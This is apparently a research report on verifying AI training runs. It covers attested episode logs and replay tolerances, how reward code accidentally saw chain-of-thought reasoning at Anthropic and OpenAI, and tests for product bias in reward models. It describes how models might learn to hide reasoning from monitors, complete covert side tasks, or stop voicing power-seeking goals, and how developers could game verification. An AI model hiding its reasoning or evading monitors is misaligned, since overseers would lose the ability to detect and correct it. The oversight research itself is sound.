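If the chain computed from the episode log after the run matches the one the hardware signed, nothing entered the trainer that isn't in the log. However, the chains will also match if the log contains a false reward.

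Their AMD prototype took 1.51 milliseconds to hash each 4 KB of input. At that speed, hashing the token numbers for the whole run would take about four hours, which is tolerable. Hashing 400 GB of weights for a single load would take 41 hours, so the weights would need a faster method.

Huang and colleagues treat a crash caused by a legitimate input as a reliability problem, not an attack. That distinction is less useful in reinforcement learning, where the policy writes much of the input. Suppose the policy happened to write text that triggered a bug in the scoring program and raised its reward. The log would contain the text and the chain would match, so the verifier would notice the error only by running a corrected program on that episode.

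Guo and colleagues attest each step of a computation separately. They built their system for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Every step, such as cleaning a dataset or averaging the organisations' updates, produces a signed record with hashes of its code, inputs and outputs. An auditor links two records wherever an output of one is an input of the other, and compares the resulting graph with the expected one.

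For the example run, the steps could be generating an episode, scoring it and updating the weights. If an operator changed a reward on its way from the grader to the trainer, the trainer's input would match no grader's output, and the graph would be missing a link. If the operator left out a step, such as the one that removes the reasoning, the graph would have the wrong shape.

With 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, the records took up 162 MB, and an auditor needed 19 seconds to check them. The whole system slowed training by less than 12%. If each participant made two records per round, there were about 200,000 records. At three records per episode, the example run would produce 3 million. At the same size and checking speed per record, these would take up roughly 2.4 GB and need about five minutes to check.

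Guo and colleagues run the steps in what they call exclaves, which protect a program from interference but don't try to keep its data secret. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor, so an attacker who reads the program's memory still can't forge a record. This suits the example run, since the developer operates the machines and doesn't need to keep the data secret from itself. The protection depends on the key staying secret. The prototype only emulates exclaves, because real ones need changes to AMD's firmware.

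Each record proves that the code produced this output from this input at least once. An operator could still rerun a grader and forward only its highest score, so the trainer's rule of one score per episode remains necessary.

### Why reruns don't match exactly

Replaying an update doesn't show where the episodes came from. A developer could write an answer praising its own product, log it as an episode with a reward of 1, and train the policy on text it never produced. A verifier could generate the episode again from the logged weights and seed, but as with the coding tasks, the result often won't match even when the developer was honest. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also notes this problem.

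The main reason is that rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because the computer rounds −99,999,999 to −100,000,000. The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on its model, its software and how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and gave 80 different answers. After the first different token, the rest of the episode can differ, including the environment's replies.

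Karvonen and colleagues check a text by feeding its logged tokens to the model in a single pass, which is often three to five times as fast as generating them. At each position, the verifier works out which token it would have chosen with the same seed and measures how far the logged token fell short of that choice. More than 98% of honestly generated tokens match exactly, while a hand-written answer would match much less often.

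The seeds should come from the key that the developer committed to before the run, as they do for the hidden tests. If the developer could pick seeds freely, it might try hundreds to get the answer it wanted from the policy.

The verifier also has to decide how much mismatch to accept. Karvonen and colleagues set the limit from honest runs on trusted hardware and could then detect a model reduced to 4-bit precision almost perfectly from 300 tokens. When they allowed two types of GPU, honest results varied more and the limit had to be looser. For one model, this made it hard to tell a sampling temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0.

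For a grader, tolerance matters most when two scores are nearly tied. Suppose the grader gives a score of 7 a probability of 46% and a score of 8 a probability of 44%. Rounding could turn an honest 7 into an 8, so the verifier has to accept either. A developer could exploit this by recording the 8 whenever the answer recommends its product. Each score would pass, but the verifier could detect the pattern across many scores. If 60 of 3,000 regraded scores differ, noise alone should raise about 30 and lower about 30, with a standard deviation of about 4. If 45 of the changes favour the developer's product, the verifier should reject the log.

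Replayed updates have a similar problem. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes proof-of-learning, an older kind of training log, in which an update counts as valid if the replayed weights are within a distance ε of the logged ones. A developer could push every update by almost ε in the same direction. Over 500 updates, honest rounding errors in random directions add up to about 22ε (√500 ≈ 22), but the deliberate pushes add up to almost 500ε. If ε is 1% of the length of a typical update, the pushes are equivalent to about five full updates, and the distance rule alone wouldn't reveal them even if the verifier replayed all 500. The verifier should also compare the directions of the discrepancies.

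The best remedy is to reduce the tolerance the verifier needs. On the same hardware, Liu and Sharma found that a small training run gave identical losses with and without their system. For text generation, *LLM-42* (2026) lets the server produce tokens at normal speed, recomputes them in batches of a fixed shape, and rolls back any that differ before releasing them. If the developer used such methods on one type of GPU, a verifier with the same type could demand exact matches and treat any difference as suspicious.

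### Before, after and beside the logged run

A complete log covers only the training between its first and last weights. Before the example run, the developer could have trained the policy to favour its products, then started the 500 honest updates from those weights. Liu and Sharma make no claim about the starting weights and assume that the verifier can inspect them. For the example run, the developer should either show that the starting weights are the last entry in an earlier log or limit its claim to the run itself. In the second case, a verifier can put the same questions to the starting and final weights and compare how often each recommends the developer's products.

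After the run, the developer may fine-tune the model again or reduce its precision to make it cheaper to serve. Either step changes the hash, so the released weights no longer match any entry in the log. Reducing precision is a fixed computation that the developer could attest with a signed record like those of Guo and colleagues, but further fine-tuning needs its own log.

A verifier who has the released weights can also look for traces of undeclared training. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares a released model with a reference checkpoint to infer whether particular prompts were used in reinforcement learning. The traces are weak for prompts that the starting model already handled well. The verifier must also guess which prompts to test, so the method can support a suspicion but can't rule out undeclared training.

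Even if both ends are secure, the developer may have chosen this run from several. Suppose it trains the policy ten times with different random seeds, and the rate at which the final model recommends the developer's products has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across runs. The highest of the ten rates will be about 3 points above the average. The developer can publish the fully accurate log of that run and delete the other nine.

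Liu and Sharma deal with this by having the verifier register one attempt for each nonce and reject any run that stops early. That rule is too strict for a run of several weeks, which will probably crash at some point. The verifier could instead register every start and require the log of every attempt, including the failed ones. It should treat a return to an earlier checkpoint the same way. If the developer goes back from update 350 to update 300 because it dislikes the results, the verifier already has L₃₅₀ from the abandoned branch and can ask to see that branch.

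Registration doesn't help with runs that the developer never registers. The developer could choose its preferred seed and reward weights on unregistered machines, then repeat that run officially. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes finding hidden runs by having chips record hashes of their memory at random times. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the owner to account for each hash with a training record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that such logging was one to five years away.

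Smaller training runs take more inspections to catch. For an owner of 100,000 chips, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* calculates that a 90% chance of catching a run as large as GPT-3's would take about 24,300 inspections a year, while a run about 30 times larger would take 771. Reinforcement learning that starts from a finished model can use much less computing than training the model from scratch, and a developer comparing seeds could reduce it further by using a smaller policy. Inspections that reliably find a hidden pretraining run could therefore miss the trial runs in which the developer picked its reward weights.

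## Testing what information reaches the reward

The episode log establishes which rewards went into each update, but a reward alone doesn't show what its scorer read. In the example run, the developer claims that no scorer received the chain of thought. If true, this would help keep the reasoning useful to monitors. For example, OpenAI notes that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

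Models seem to have little ability to disguise their reasoning on request. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests that gave more than 13 models instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the chain of thought. The models succeeded between 0.1% and 36.1% of the time, with most below 10%. They controlled their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. These tests measure instruction following, though, and hundreds of training updates with a scorer that reads the reasoning could teach a model habits that it can't adopt on request.

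### Exposures at Anthropic and OpenAI

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. In some cases that code included preference models, which are reward models trained on comparisons. The error affected three kinds of environment: operating software through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives no percentage for them.

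Anthropic doesn't explain how it found the error, and it redacted part of the passage. Before training, it had checked environments for exploitable rewards and for mismatches between prompts and rewards, and it monitored episodes during training. These checks found many other problems, but Anthropic doesn't say that either one inspected what the reward code received. A monitor that reads transcripts would probably miss this error, because the transcript looks the same whether or not a grader reads the reasoning afterwards.

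Anthropic also doesn't know whether the exposure significantly changed the model's reasoning. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The exposure might have contributed to this increase, but so might the model's greater ability. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 can't separate the two explanations, because the same error affected both models.

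*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought), by the safety research group Redwood Research, recounts two other cases. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Claude Opus 4's reasoning to its oversight, apparently because the company hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid this.

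Redwood Research guesses that the largest error happened because many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It also points out that Anthropic's safety claims don't depend much on reading the chain of thought, so it doesn't consider the incidents representative of the company's safety work.

According to Redwood Research, a similar mistake by OpenAI affected 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the mistake after building a system that automatically detects such exposure and running it on past training runs.

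### A correct measurement of faulty code

Hardware attestation would not have prevented any of these errors. Suppose a reward program in the example run should send the grader only the policy's final answer, but a programmer mistakenly joins the output's reasoning and answer fields into one string. The developer hashes the program, lists the hash in the manifest, and loads the program on attested machines. The quote is genuine and the hash matches its reference value, so the verifier correctly concludes that the developer ran the listed program, but these checks do not reveal the mistake in it.

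Anthropic could have published valid quotes for all three models while the error persisted. An outsider reading the source might have noticed the error, but would have had to read every environment's reward code with this question in mind.

Attestation would help more after the discovery. If measured code logs which version of each reward program scored which episode, the developer can list every affected episode and training update, and a verifier can confirm the count. The input hash in each signed score would also confirm that the text given to the grader included the reasoning.

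### Reading what the scorer received

The simplest check is for a person to read the exact input to the reward function for a random sample of episodes. As with replayed updates, the chance of finding at least one fault in n episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the share of faulty episodes. The table applies this formula to the three cases, using 0.01% for the earlier Opus 4.6 error, which affected a smaller share of episodes.

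| Share of episodes with the fault | Affected episodes in a run of one million | Chance of finding one in 100 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80,000 | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 15,000 | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1% | About 30,000 |

Redwood Research estimates that someone could have noticed the large error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 within a few hours. That seems plausible, since 100 inputs at two minutes each take a little over three hours. The 30,000 inputs in the last row would take 1,000 hours.

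The sample has to contain the scorer's actual input, after the program has filled in the template. A reader who sees only the saved transcript or the empty template could miss the mistake. The reader also has to know that reasoning in the input is a fault. Without knowing this, a reader in the Opus 4 case might have seen the reasoning in every sample and reported nothing unusual.

If the scorers sign their inputs, a program can check many more episodes than a person can. It takes an episode from the log, removes the policy's reasoning tokens, applies the published template, and hashes the result. If this hash matches the one in the signed score, the grader received that text and nothing else. The program can check every episode, so it would find even a fault that affects 100 episodes in a million.

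A mismatch isn't always a fault, so a person has to look at each kind. For example, a template might include a summary of the session written by another model. If that model read the reasoning, the grader receives a condensed version of it, even though none of the original sentences appear in the input.

### Sampling by environment

Random sampling works poorly when the fault is confined to a small environment. In Anthropic's case, the error came from particular environments, so the affected episodes were not spread evenly through the run. Taking some inputs from every program that prepares text or files for a scorer works better.

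Suppose the example run has 150 such programs and the verifier reads ten inputs from each. Reading all 1,500 takes about 50 hours. If one program passes on the reasoning every time, all ten of its samples contain the fault, even if it handles only 100 of the million episodes. Drawing 1,500 inputs at random from the whole run would find that program only 14% of the time. If a program passes on the reasoning in a quarter of its episodes, at least one of its ten samples contains the fault 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

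The verifier also has to spread the samples over time, because reward code can change during the run and each new version needs its own ten samples. Redwood Research suggests that auditors may need to look harder at parts of training that have an unusually large influence on the model, and gives the earlier Opus 4.6 error near the end of training as an example. Some faults appear only in unusual episodes, such as those that reach the length limit, use a rare tool or restart after a crash. Sampling a few inputs from each of these groups takes little extra work.

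Drawing equal samples from each program works well for finding faults but gives a misleading estimate of the share of episodes affected. If six of 150 programs are faulty, that is 4% of programs, but those six might have scored 8% of the episodes. To estimate the share correctly, the verifier has to weight each program by the number of episodes it scored.

The developer has no representative episodes to sample before launch. Redwood Research acknowledges this problem and notes that a check after one model's training could still protect the next model. In the example run, the developer can feed invented episodes through all 150 programs before the first update, then sample real inputs after the first ten updates.

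### Altering only the reasoning

A verifier can also test the reward function without reading its input. Redwood Research proposes taking saved episodes, changing only the chain of thought, and checking whether the score changes. The rest of the episode has to stay identical, because if the policy wrote a new answer after the altered reasoning, a different score could reflect the new answer.

The choice of alteration determines which faults the test can find.

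| Change to the reasoning | What a different score would suggest |
|---|---|
| Delete it | The reward depends on the reasoning or its length |
| Replace it with reasoning of the same length from another episode | The reward depends on its content |
| Add an admission of cheating | The scorer penalises candour |
| Add a request for full marks | A grader reads the reasoning and follows instructions in it |

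Deleting the reasoning would also reveal a penalty for thinking tokens, which the developer has to declare as an exception.

If the reward code always gives the same output for the same input, a single score that changes when part of the input is altered proves that the reward depends on that part. A grader that samples its reply may change its score even when the input stays the same, so the verifier first has to measure how often this happens. For example, it might grade 1,000 unaltered episodes twice and find that the two scores differ in 200 of them. It then grades another 1,000 episodes once unaltered and once with altered reasoning. If the scores differ in 260 of these, the excess of 60 is more than three standard deviations, which is strong evidence that the reasoning affects the score. An excess of 20 would be about one standard deviation, so the test could easily miss a grader that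 reacts to the reasoning in 2% of episodes.

Comparing the scorers' inputs avoids the noise. The verifier puts a random string into the reasoning of a test episode and searches for it in everything the scorers receive. If the string appears, the reasoning reached a scorer, even if the score stayed the same. This test can't detect a model that reads the reasoning and passes on a paraphrase, so the verifier should also compare hashes of the scorers' inputs before and after altering the reasoning.

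The input test checks what a scorer receives, and the score test checks what affects its score. A program that receives the whole episode but uses only the answer therefore fails the input test and passes the score test. To claim, as in the example run, that no scorer received the chain of thought, the developer would have to stop passing it to that program. This is sensible anyway, since a later version might start using the reasoning.

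### Removing the reasoning in attested code

Tests find faults in existing reward programs, but the developer can also make the mistake much harder to commit. One measured program can take each finished episode, remove the reasoning, and give the rest to the scorers. Writing c for the chain of thought and v for everything else, the aim is that

R(c, v) = R(c′, v) for any two chains of thought c and c′

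A scorer that never receives c, or anything computed from it, satisfies this automatically. With the filter in place, a reviewer can focus on one short program and its connections instead of 150 reward programs by different teams. The launch measurement is then much more useful, because its hash identifies a program that someone has checked for this property.

The filter should rely on the policy server's record of which tokens belong to the reasoning, because searching the text for markers is riskier. A filter that deletes everything between the opening and closing markers may pass everything on if an episode reaches its length limit before the policy closes its reasoning. The policy could also learn to write a closing marker early and continue its reasoning in the visible part. Episodes with several turns need care too, because the prompt for a later turn may contain reasoning from an earlier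 one.

The scorers must have no other way to obtain the reasoning. They should accept episodes only over an attested connection from the filter, and they shouldn't be able to read the episode log or the trainer's data buffer. Error-logging software can also expose the reasoning if it copies a whole episode into a file that a test script reads. Putting random strings into the reasoning of a few test episodes each day would help find such leaks.

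The rule has to cover programs that discard episodes as well as those that score them. If a filter reads the reasoning and drops episodes in which the model admits to cheating, the reasoning affects the updates even though no scorer read it. Anthropic describes something similar in supervised training, where filters with access to the chain of thought selected some of the earlier models' transcripts used to train Mythos Preview.

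### Reasoning that reaches the reward anyway

Even a perfect filter doesn't stop training from changing the chain of thought. For an answer v written after reasoning c, the gradient of the objective is

∇J = E[ R(v) · (∇ log π(c) + ∇ log π(v | c)) ]

The reward depends only on v, but it multiplies the gradient for the reasoning tokens too. Training therefore reinforces whatever reasoning precedes well-scored answers. This is intended, because it is how a model learns to reason better. The filter only ensures that the wording of the reasoning does not affect the reward for a given answer.

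The visible answer can also contain reasoning. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview sometimes writes text that resembles its private thinking in turns that users see. Graders read those turns, so training may make this text look friendlier, and the change may carry over to the private reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that this could make the model less likely to mention secrets in its private reasoning. The same could happen in the example run if the policy reasons in code comments.

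Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that this is a bigger problem than the accidental exposures. He guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. He attributes much of the difference to training that in effect optimises the reasoning, partly because the models don't distinguish sharply between the thinking section and the answer. This is an informed guess, and no experiment has yet separated the causes.

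A verifier can at least measure how much reasoning leaks into the visible answers. For example, it could sample 300 answers from each of ten points in the run and have reviewers mark passages that work through the problem, weigh options or comment on the grader. If the share of answers with such passages rises from 2% to 15%, the policy is moving its reasoning into the part that graders read.

Reasoning habits can also come from earlier models. Anthropic began Mythos Preview's training with supervised learning on reasoning transcripts from previous Claude models. Those models had learned from older ones, some of which had an incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. An exclusion claim about one run is therefore weak evidence about the habits in its starting weights. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI also sometimes trains models on their predecessors' outputs, so a model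 could inherit the effects of an exposure that OpenAI has since fixed.

Information can also reach the reward through people. A researcher may read the chain of thought, notice that the policy is exploiting a test, and repair the test. The next reward then depends indirectly on the reasoning. Anthropic doesn't train directly against its monitors but sometimes acts on what they find. To limit the effect, it turns the problem into a small separate evaluation, develops the remedy against that, and takes the training data from a third source. Banning such repairs would be unwise, because the faulty test would keep rewarding the exploit. The developer in the example run should log each repair with its reason, and state that the exclusion claim covers only automated scoring.

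### Redwood's review of OpenAI's evidence

After an exposure, the developer has to determine how much harm it did. OpenAI investigated its own case and concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect on how well monitors could read its models. Redwood Research reviewed an early draft and mostly agreed. Its reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the exposure had raised about deploying the models.

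OpenAI's main evidence was that the affected graders gave similar scores with and without the chain of thought, and that a measure of how easily monitors could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Like the alteration test, comparing graders can miss a small effect because of ordinary variation. OpenAI found that graders with access to the reasoning agreed with graders without it about as often as two graders without it agreed when their prompts differed slightly. Redwood Research considers it plausible that such prompt differences lead graders without access to disagree 3% of the time, in which case the comparison can't rule out a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning.

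Suppose, as the reviewer does, that access shifts the score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases. If all the shifts go the same way, the average score changes by 0.01 points. If repeated grades of the same text have a standard deviation of one point, a paired comparison would need about 157,000 episodes to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. That is more than half of the episodes the in-house grader scores in the example run.

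A small effect could still matter in a large enough run. Redwood Research supposes, for illustration, that the affected model trained on ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of the episodes were exposed and the reasoning changed 1% of their scores, the changed scores would cover 1.5 billion tokens.

The reviewer assumes that the reasoning's effect on the policy is proportional to its share of the variation in reward, which is reasonable for the plain update rule. If the program also divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, a deduction of 0.01 for reasoning can count as much as an outright failure, as it did for the minor style fault. Noise in the other scores would usually hide such a small difference, but if the rewards in a group were otherwise equal, the reasoning would determine the whole update.

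In the reviewer's most worrying example, the policy mentions misaligned, power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the exposed episodes, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. They would make up 15 in a million of the episodes in the whole run. (Redwood Research gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The policy could learn to stop mentioning such goals without changing the monitoring measure. The reviewer put the chance that the exposure had suppressed such statements at about 3%. The alteration test could check for this directly by adding such a statement to saved reasoning and regrading the episodes.

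OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately let graders see the reasoning. All but one of them exposed the reasoning in more samples than the training of any affected released model had, and the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured didn't change substantially. Redwood Research found this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but was less sure about rare admissions, which might respond to training at a different speed.

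### What depended on undisclosed facts

The reviewer could not independently judge how much pressure the exposure had put on the model, because OpenAI treats the scale of its reinforcement learning as a trade secret. OpenAI staff also said that the scenario with rare admissions was unlikely, but they could not share their reasons. They added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing.

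Redwood Research considers three ways to treat the remaining gaps. If readers assume the missing facts support OpenAI, its conclusion looks very reasonable. If they ignore claims made without evidence, it looks somewhat weaker. If they assume OpenAI chose what to publish to persuade them, the evidence is not convincing at all. Attestation is meant for this last group, who don't want to rely on the developer's good faith.

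An episode log could fill some of these gaps without revealing the scale of the run. A verifier with confidential access could count the exposed episodes and confirm only that an experiment had exposed more episodes. It could also publish a ratio the reviewer asked for, the average difference between scores given with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training.

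thezvi reports that outside assessors such as Apollo Research now have some of this access at OpenAI, and that it can include source code. Apollo will also assess whether the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns only from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it. The agreement uses "attestation" to mean a company's statement, with no hardware involved.

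### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that safety cases for AI models can yet be as rigorous as those in these fields. By November, OpenAI listed safety cases among its new processes and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage.

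The September guidelines, according to The Indian Express, also recommend storing agents' transcripts where they can't be edited later. This would help developers investigate an exposure, but only if they also save what each scorer received. Transcripts alone would not have revealed any of the errors at Anthropic or OpenAI.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, so a claim about who sees the chain of thought fits them well. For the example run, the developer could submit the filter's source code and hash, the results of sending planted strings through all 150 reward programs, and a list of permitted exceptions such as the length penalty. After the first ten updates, it could add the sampled inputs and the first measurement of reasoning in visible answers. If a planted string or sampled input shows that a scorer can see the reasoning, the developer can stop and fix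 the fault with 490 updates left.

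## Finding out what a reward model rewards

The developer in the example run also claims that no part of the reward favours its own products. The manifest identifies the reward model by a hash of its weights, but nobody can tell from a hash whether a model prefers those products. Someone has to give the model texts and look at the scores. Because the developer keeps the weights secret, an outsider needs both a good test and a way to run it on a private model.

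### Two answers that differ only in a name

Suppose the developer sells a database called Alder, and a rival sells a comparable one called Birch. A user asks which database would suit a five-person accounting firm. The tester has the reward model score the answer "Choose Alder. It backs up your files every night and costs about €40 a month", then score the same text with "Birch" in place of "Alder". If the rewards are 0.74 and 0.71, the reward model scores Alder 0.03 higher on this question.

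One pair could reflect a quirk of wording, so the tester averages over many questions. If the differences have a standard deviation of s from pair to pair, the number of pairs needed to detect an average bias d is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² s² / d²

with the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detection as for the panels of raters.

| Average bias to detect | Pairs if s = 0.05 | Pairs if s = 0.1 | Pairs if s = 0.2 |
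|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49 | 196 | 784 |
| 0.01 | 196 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 0.005 | 784 | 3,136 | 12,544 |

The developer promised that swapping the names would change the average reward by less than 0.01. Testing this takes 784 pairs if s is 0.1. If the tester instead compared unrelated answers about the two products, and their rewards had a standard deviation of 0.2, it would need 6,272 answers about each product.

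To support the developer's claim, the whole confidence interval for the bias should lie between −0.01 and 0.01, because failing to find a bias doesn't prove that it is small. If the true bias is zero, about 860 pairs give an 80% chance of meeting this requirement. If it is 0.005, the claim is still true, but the same chance takes about 2,500 pairs.

The tester should also swap names in both directions. An answer written about Alder may mention a feature that Birch lacks, so the swapped copy is false and a good reward model should score it lower. If b is the bias toward Alder and e is this penalty, the measured preference for Alder is b + e when starting from answers about Alder and b − e when starting from answers about Birch. The average of the two is b.

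An average can hide a strong bias in a narrow area. If a preference of 0.2 appears only in questions from business customers, and those make up 5% of all questions, the average preference is 0.01. The tester therefore needs enough pairs for each product line and type of customer.

*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that language models had a near-total preference for certain brands when the products were otherwise identical, but the preference disappeared with any difference in quality. If reward models behave the same way, the swap test measures the bias where it is strongest, because it uses identical texts. Identical texts are still the right test, because the eight attempts at a question are often about equally good. If four recommend Alder, four recommend Birch, and the bias is 0.02, the advantages are +0.01 and −0.01. A program that divides by the group's standard deviation turns these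 into +1 and −1.

A reward model might also prefer Alder because it is better known. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this problem in generated code by comparing each company's models with models from companies that had no stake in the services on offer. A tester could likewise score the same pairs with reward models from companies that don't sell databases. The comparison would help explain a bias but wouldn't excuse it, because the developer's claim covers any preference for its products, whatever the cause.

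### Attestable Audits

The tester should keep its test pairs secret from the developer, which could otherwise train the reward model to score both items in each pair equally without changing its other preferences. The developer also wants to keep the model's weights secret from the tester. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for this situation.

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the audit code and the dataset. Here, those are a program that averages the score differences and the set of pairs.
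2. A trusted execution environment starts from a published image and creates an encryption key. It attests to both the image and the key.
3. The developer checks this evidence and sends its model, encrypted for that environment. The auditor does the same with its code and dataset.
4. The environment hashes what it received, runs the audit code on the model in a sandbox, and outputs one aggregated result.
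5. It signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, code and dataset to the result, and publishes the statement in a public log.

The signed statement means that this model, tested with this code on this dataset, gave this result. In the example run, the verifier can compare the model's hash with the one in the run manifest. The audit program could also rescore 100 episodes from the log and check that the rewards match.

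Releasing only an aggregated result limits what a dishonest auditor could learn about the weights, but it also prevents any auditor from examining surprising pairs. The auditor should therefore ask in advance for the average and standard error for each product line.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which in this setup had no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, reduced to 4-bit precision, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It processed 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU, so the price per token was about 48 times as high. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with a processor that had no enclave.)

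For 784 pairs of 500-token answers, the enclave would need about five days and $45, while the GPU would need just over an hour and about a dollar. A reward model writes no text, so the real figures could be lower. Either cost is small next to that of a training run, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs to cut the overhead to perhaps five times.

The reduced precision is a bigger problem. The 4-bit model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the GPU version. In an optional step of the protocol, the environment signs a statement that it made the smaller model from the original. This isn't enough for a reward model, because a small change in precision can reverse its preferences. The audit has to use the exact version that scored the episodes.

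### Attesting a property of a model

A signed test result is one example of property attestation, in which hardware signs a measurement of some property of a model or dataset. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) does this on Intel's SGX. A short program called a measurer loads the model and test set, hashes them, computes a number such as accuracy, and has the hardware sign the hashes and the number.

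Their fairness measurement comes closest to the developer's claim. It takes the gap between two groups of people in how often the model gives a particular answer:

|P(M(X) = 0 | S = 0) − P(M(X) = 0 | S = 1)|

M(X) is the model's answer for person X, and S is the group that person belongs to. For the swap test, a measurer would replace the groups with product names and the answers with average rewards.

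In Duddu and colleagues' scheme, the verifier also keeps a list of which measurers it accepts for each property, and a trusted outside organisation certifies that the test set is suitable. Without such a certificate, a developer could truthfully attest that its reward model showed no bias on a test set unlikely to reveal any, such as 800 questions about poetry.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising proof that their attested safety filter ran as proof of safety, partly because the filter is public and a malicious developer can find ways around it. A public set of product pairs has the same weakness.

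Producing the evidence takes little time. An early poster on the system, *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs* (2024), reports that signing an accuracy result for a small image classifier took 5.68 milliseconds, while computing the accuracy took 3.5 seconds and starting the environment took 36 seconds. But the models in the full paper had at most about 15 million parameters, far fewer than a typical reward model has.

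*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models on Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For an evaluation, the signed quote covers hashes of the model, tokenizer, test set and resulting score, along with the GPU's attestation and a challenge from whoever requested the test.

Large test sets may not fit in protected memory, so the program has to read them from an untrusted disk, often in random order. An ordinary hash chain gives a different value for each order, so the system instead hashes each record together with its index and multiplies the hashes modulo a large prime. The product is the same in any order, but changes if someone alters a record or swaps its index with another record's.

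Compared with a machine already running TDX, producing this evidence for models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters added 0.9–2.5% to the time for a general-knowledge test held in memory and 7.7–11.2% when the program read the test from disk. A few thousand product pairs would fit in memory easily.

Chantasantitam and colleagues assume the weights fit on one GPU, which had 94 GB of memory in their experiments. A grader with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each needs 140 GB. They suggest reducing the precision of larger models, but doing so here would change the scorer. They also exclude physical attacks, so the audit should run on a machine the developer doesn't own.

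### Neutral scores that still promote a product

A policy can learn to recommend Alder even from a reward model that passes the swap test. As with the shortcut on coding tasks, training increases recommendations of Alder whenever the policy's answers that recommend it earn a higher average reward than its other answers, whatever the reason. The policy may write better answers about Alder because its pretraining data included the developer's documentation. If those answers earn 0.7 on average and the others 0.6, the policy shifts towards Alder even if swapping the names doesn't change the rewards.

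Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, showed this effect with a model whose better answers tended to contain a particular keyword. In pairs with similar content, the language model that ranked the answers preferred the version without the keyword 79.4% of the time. Yet in the comparisons it produced, an answer with the keyword beat one without it in 41% of cases, and the reverse happened in 0.12%.

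A reward model trained on these comparisons did favour the keyword, scoring the version with it higher in 76.9% of 1,000 matched pairs, so a swap test would have caught the bias. Hahm and colleagues then tried independent reward models, which had no bias towards the keyword and would have passed the test. Using them to pick the best of several answers still made the keyword more common. In other experiments, with reward models trained on the policy's own answers, the same kind of selection increased promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike.

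Known biases of reward models could have a similar effect. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that people chose the longer answer in 56–63% of comparisons in open datasets, and that reward models trained on such data turn this mild tendency into a strong one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found biases related to length, overconfidence and flattery in five recent reward models. If the policy knows Alder well, it may write longer and more confident answers about it. The test would show no difference, because both copies in a swapped pair have the same length and tone.

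The verifier should therefore also compute the raw gap r₁ − r₂ from the episode log. It can compare the attempts that recommend Alder with those that don't within each group of eight. This gap could be large even if the developer's narrow claim about swapped names is true, and a regulator concerned with what the released model recommends will probably care more about the gap than about that claim.

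### Scoring late episodes

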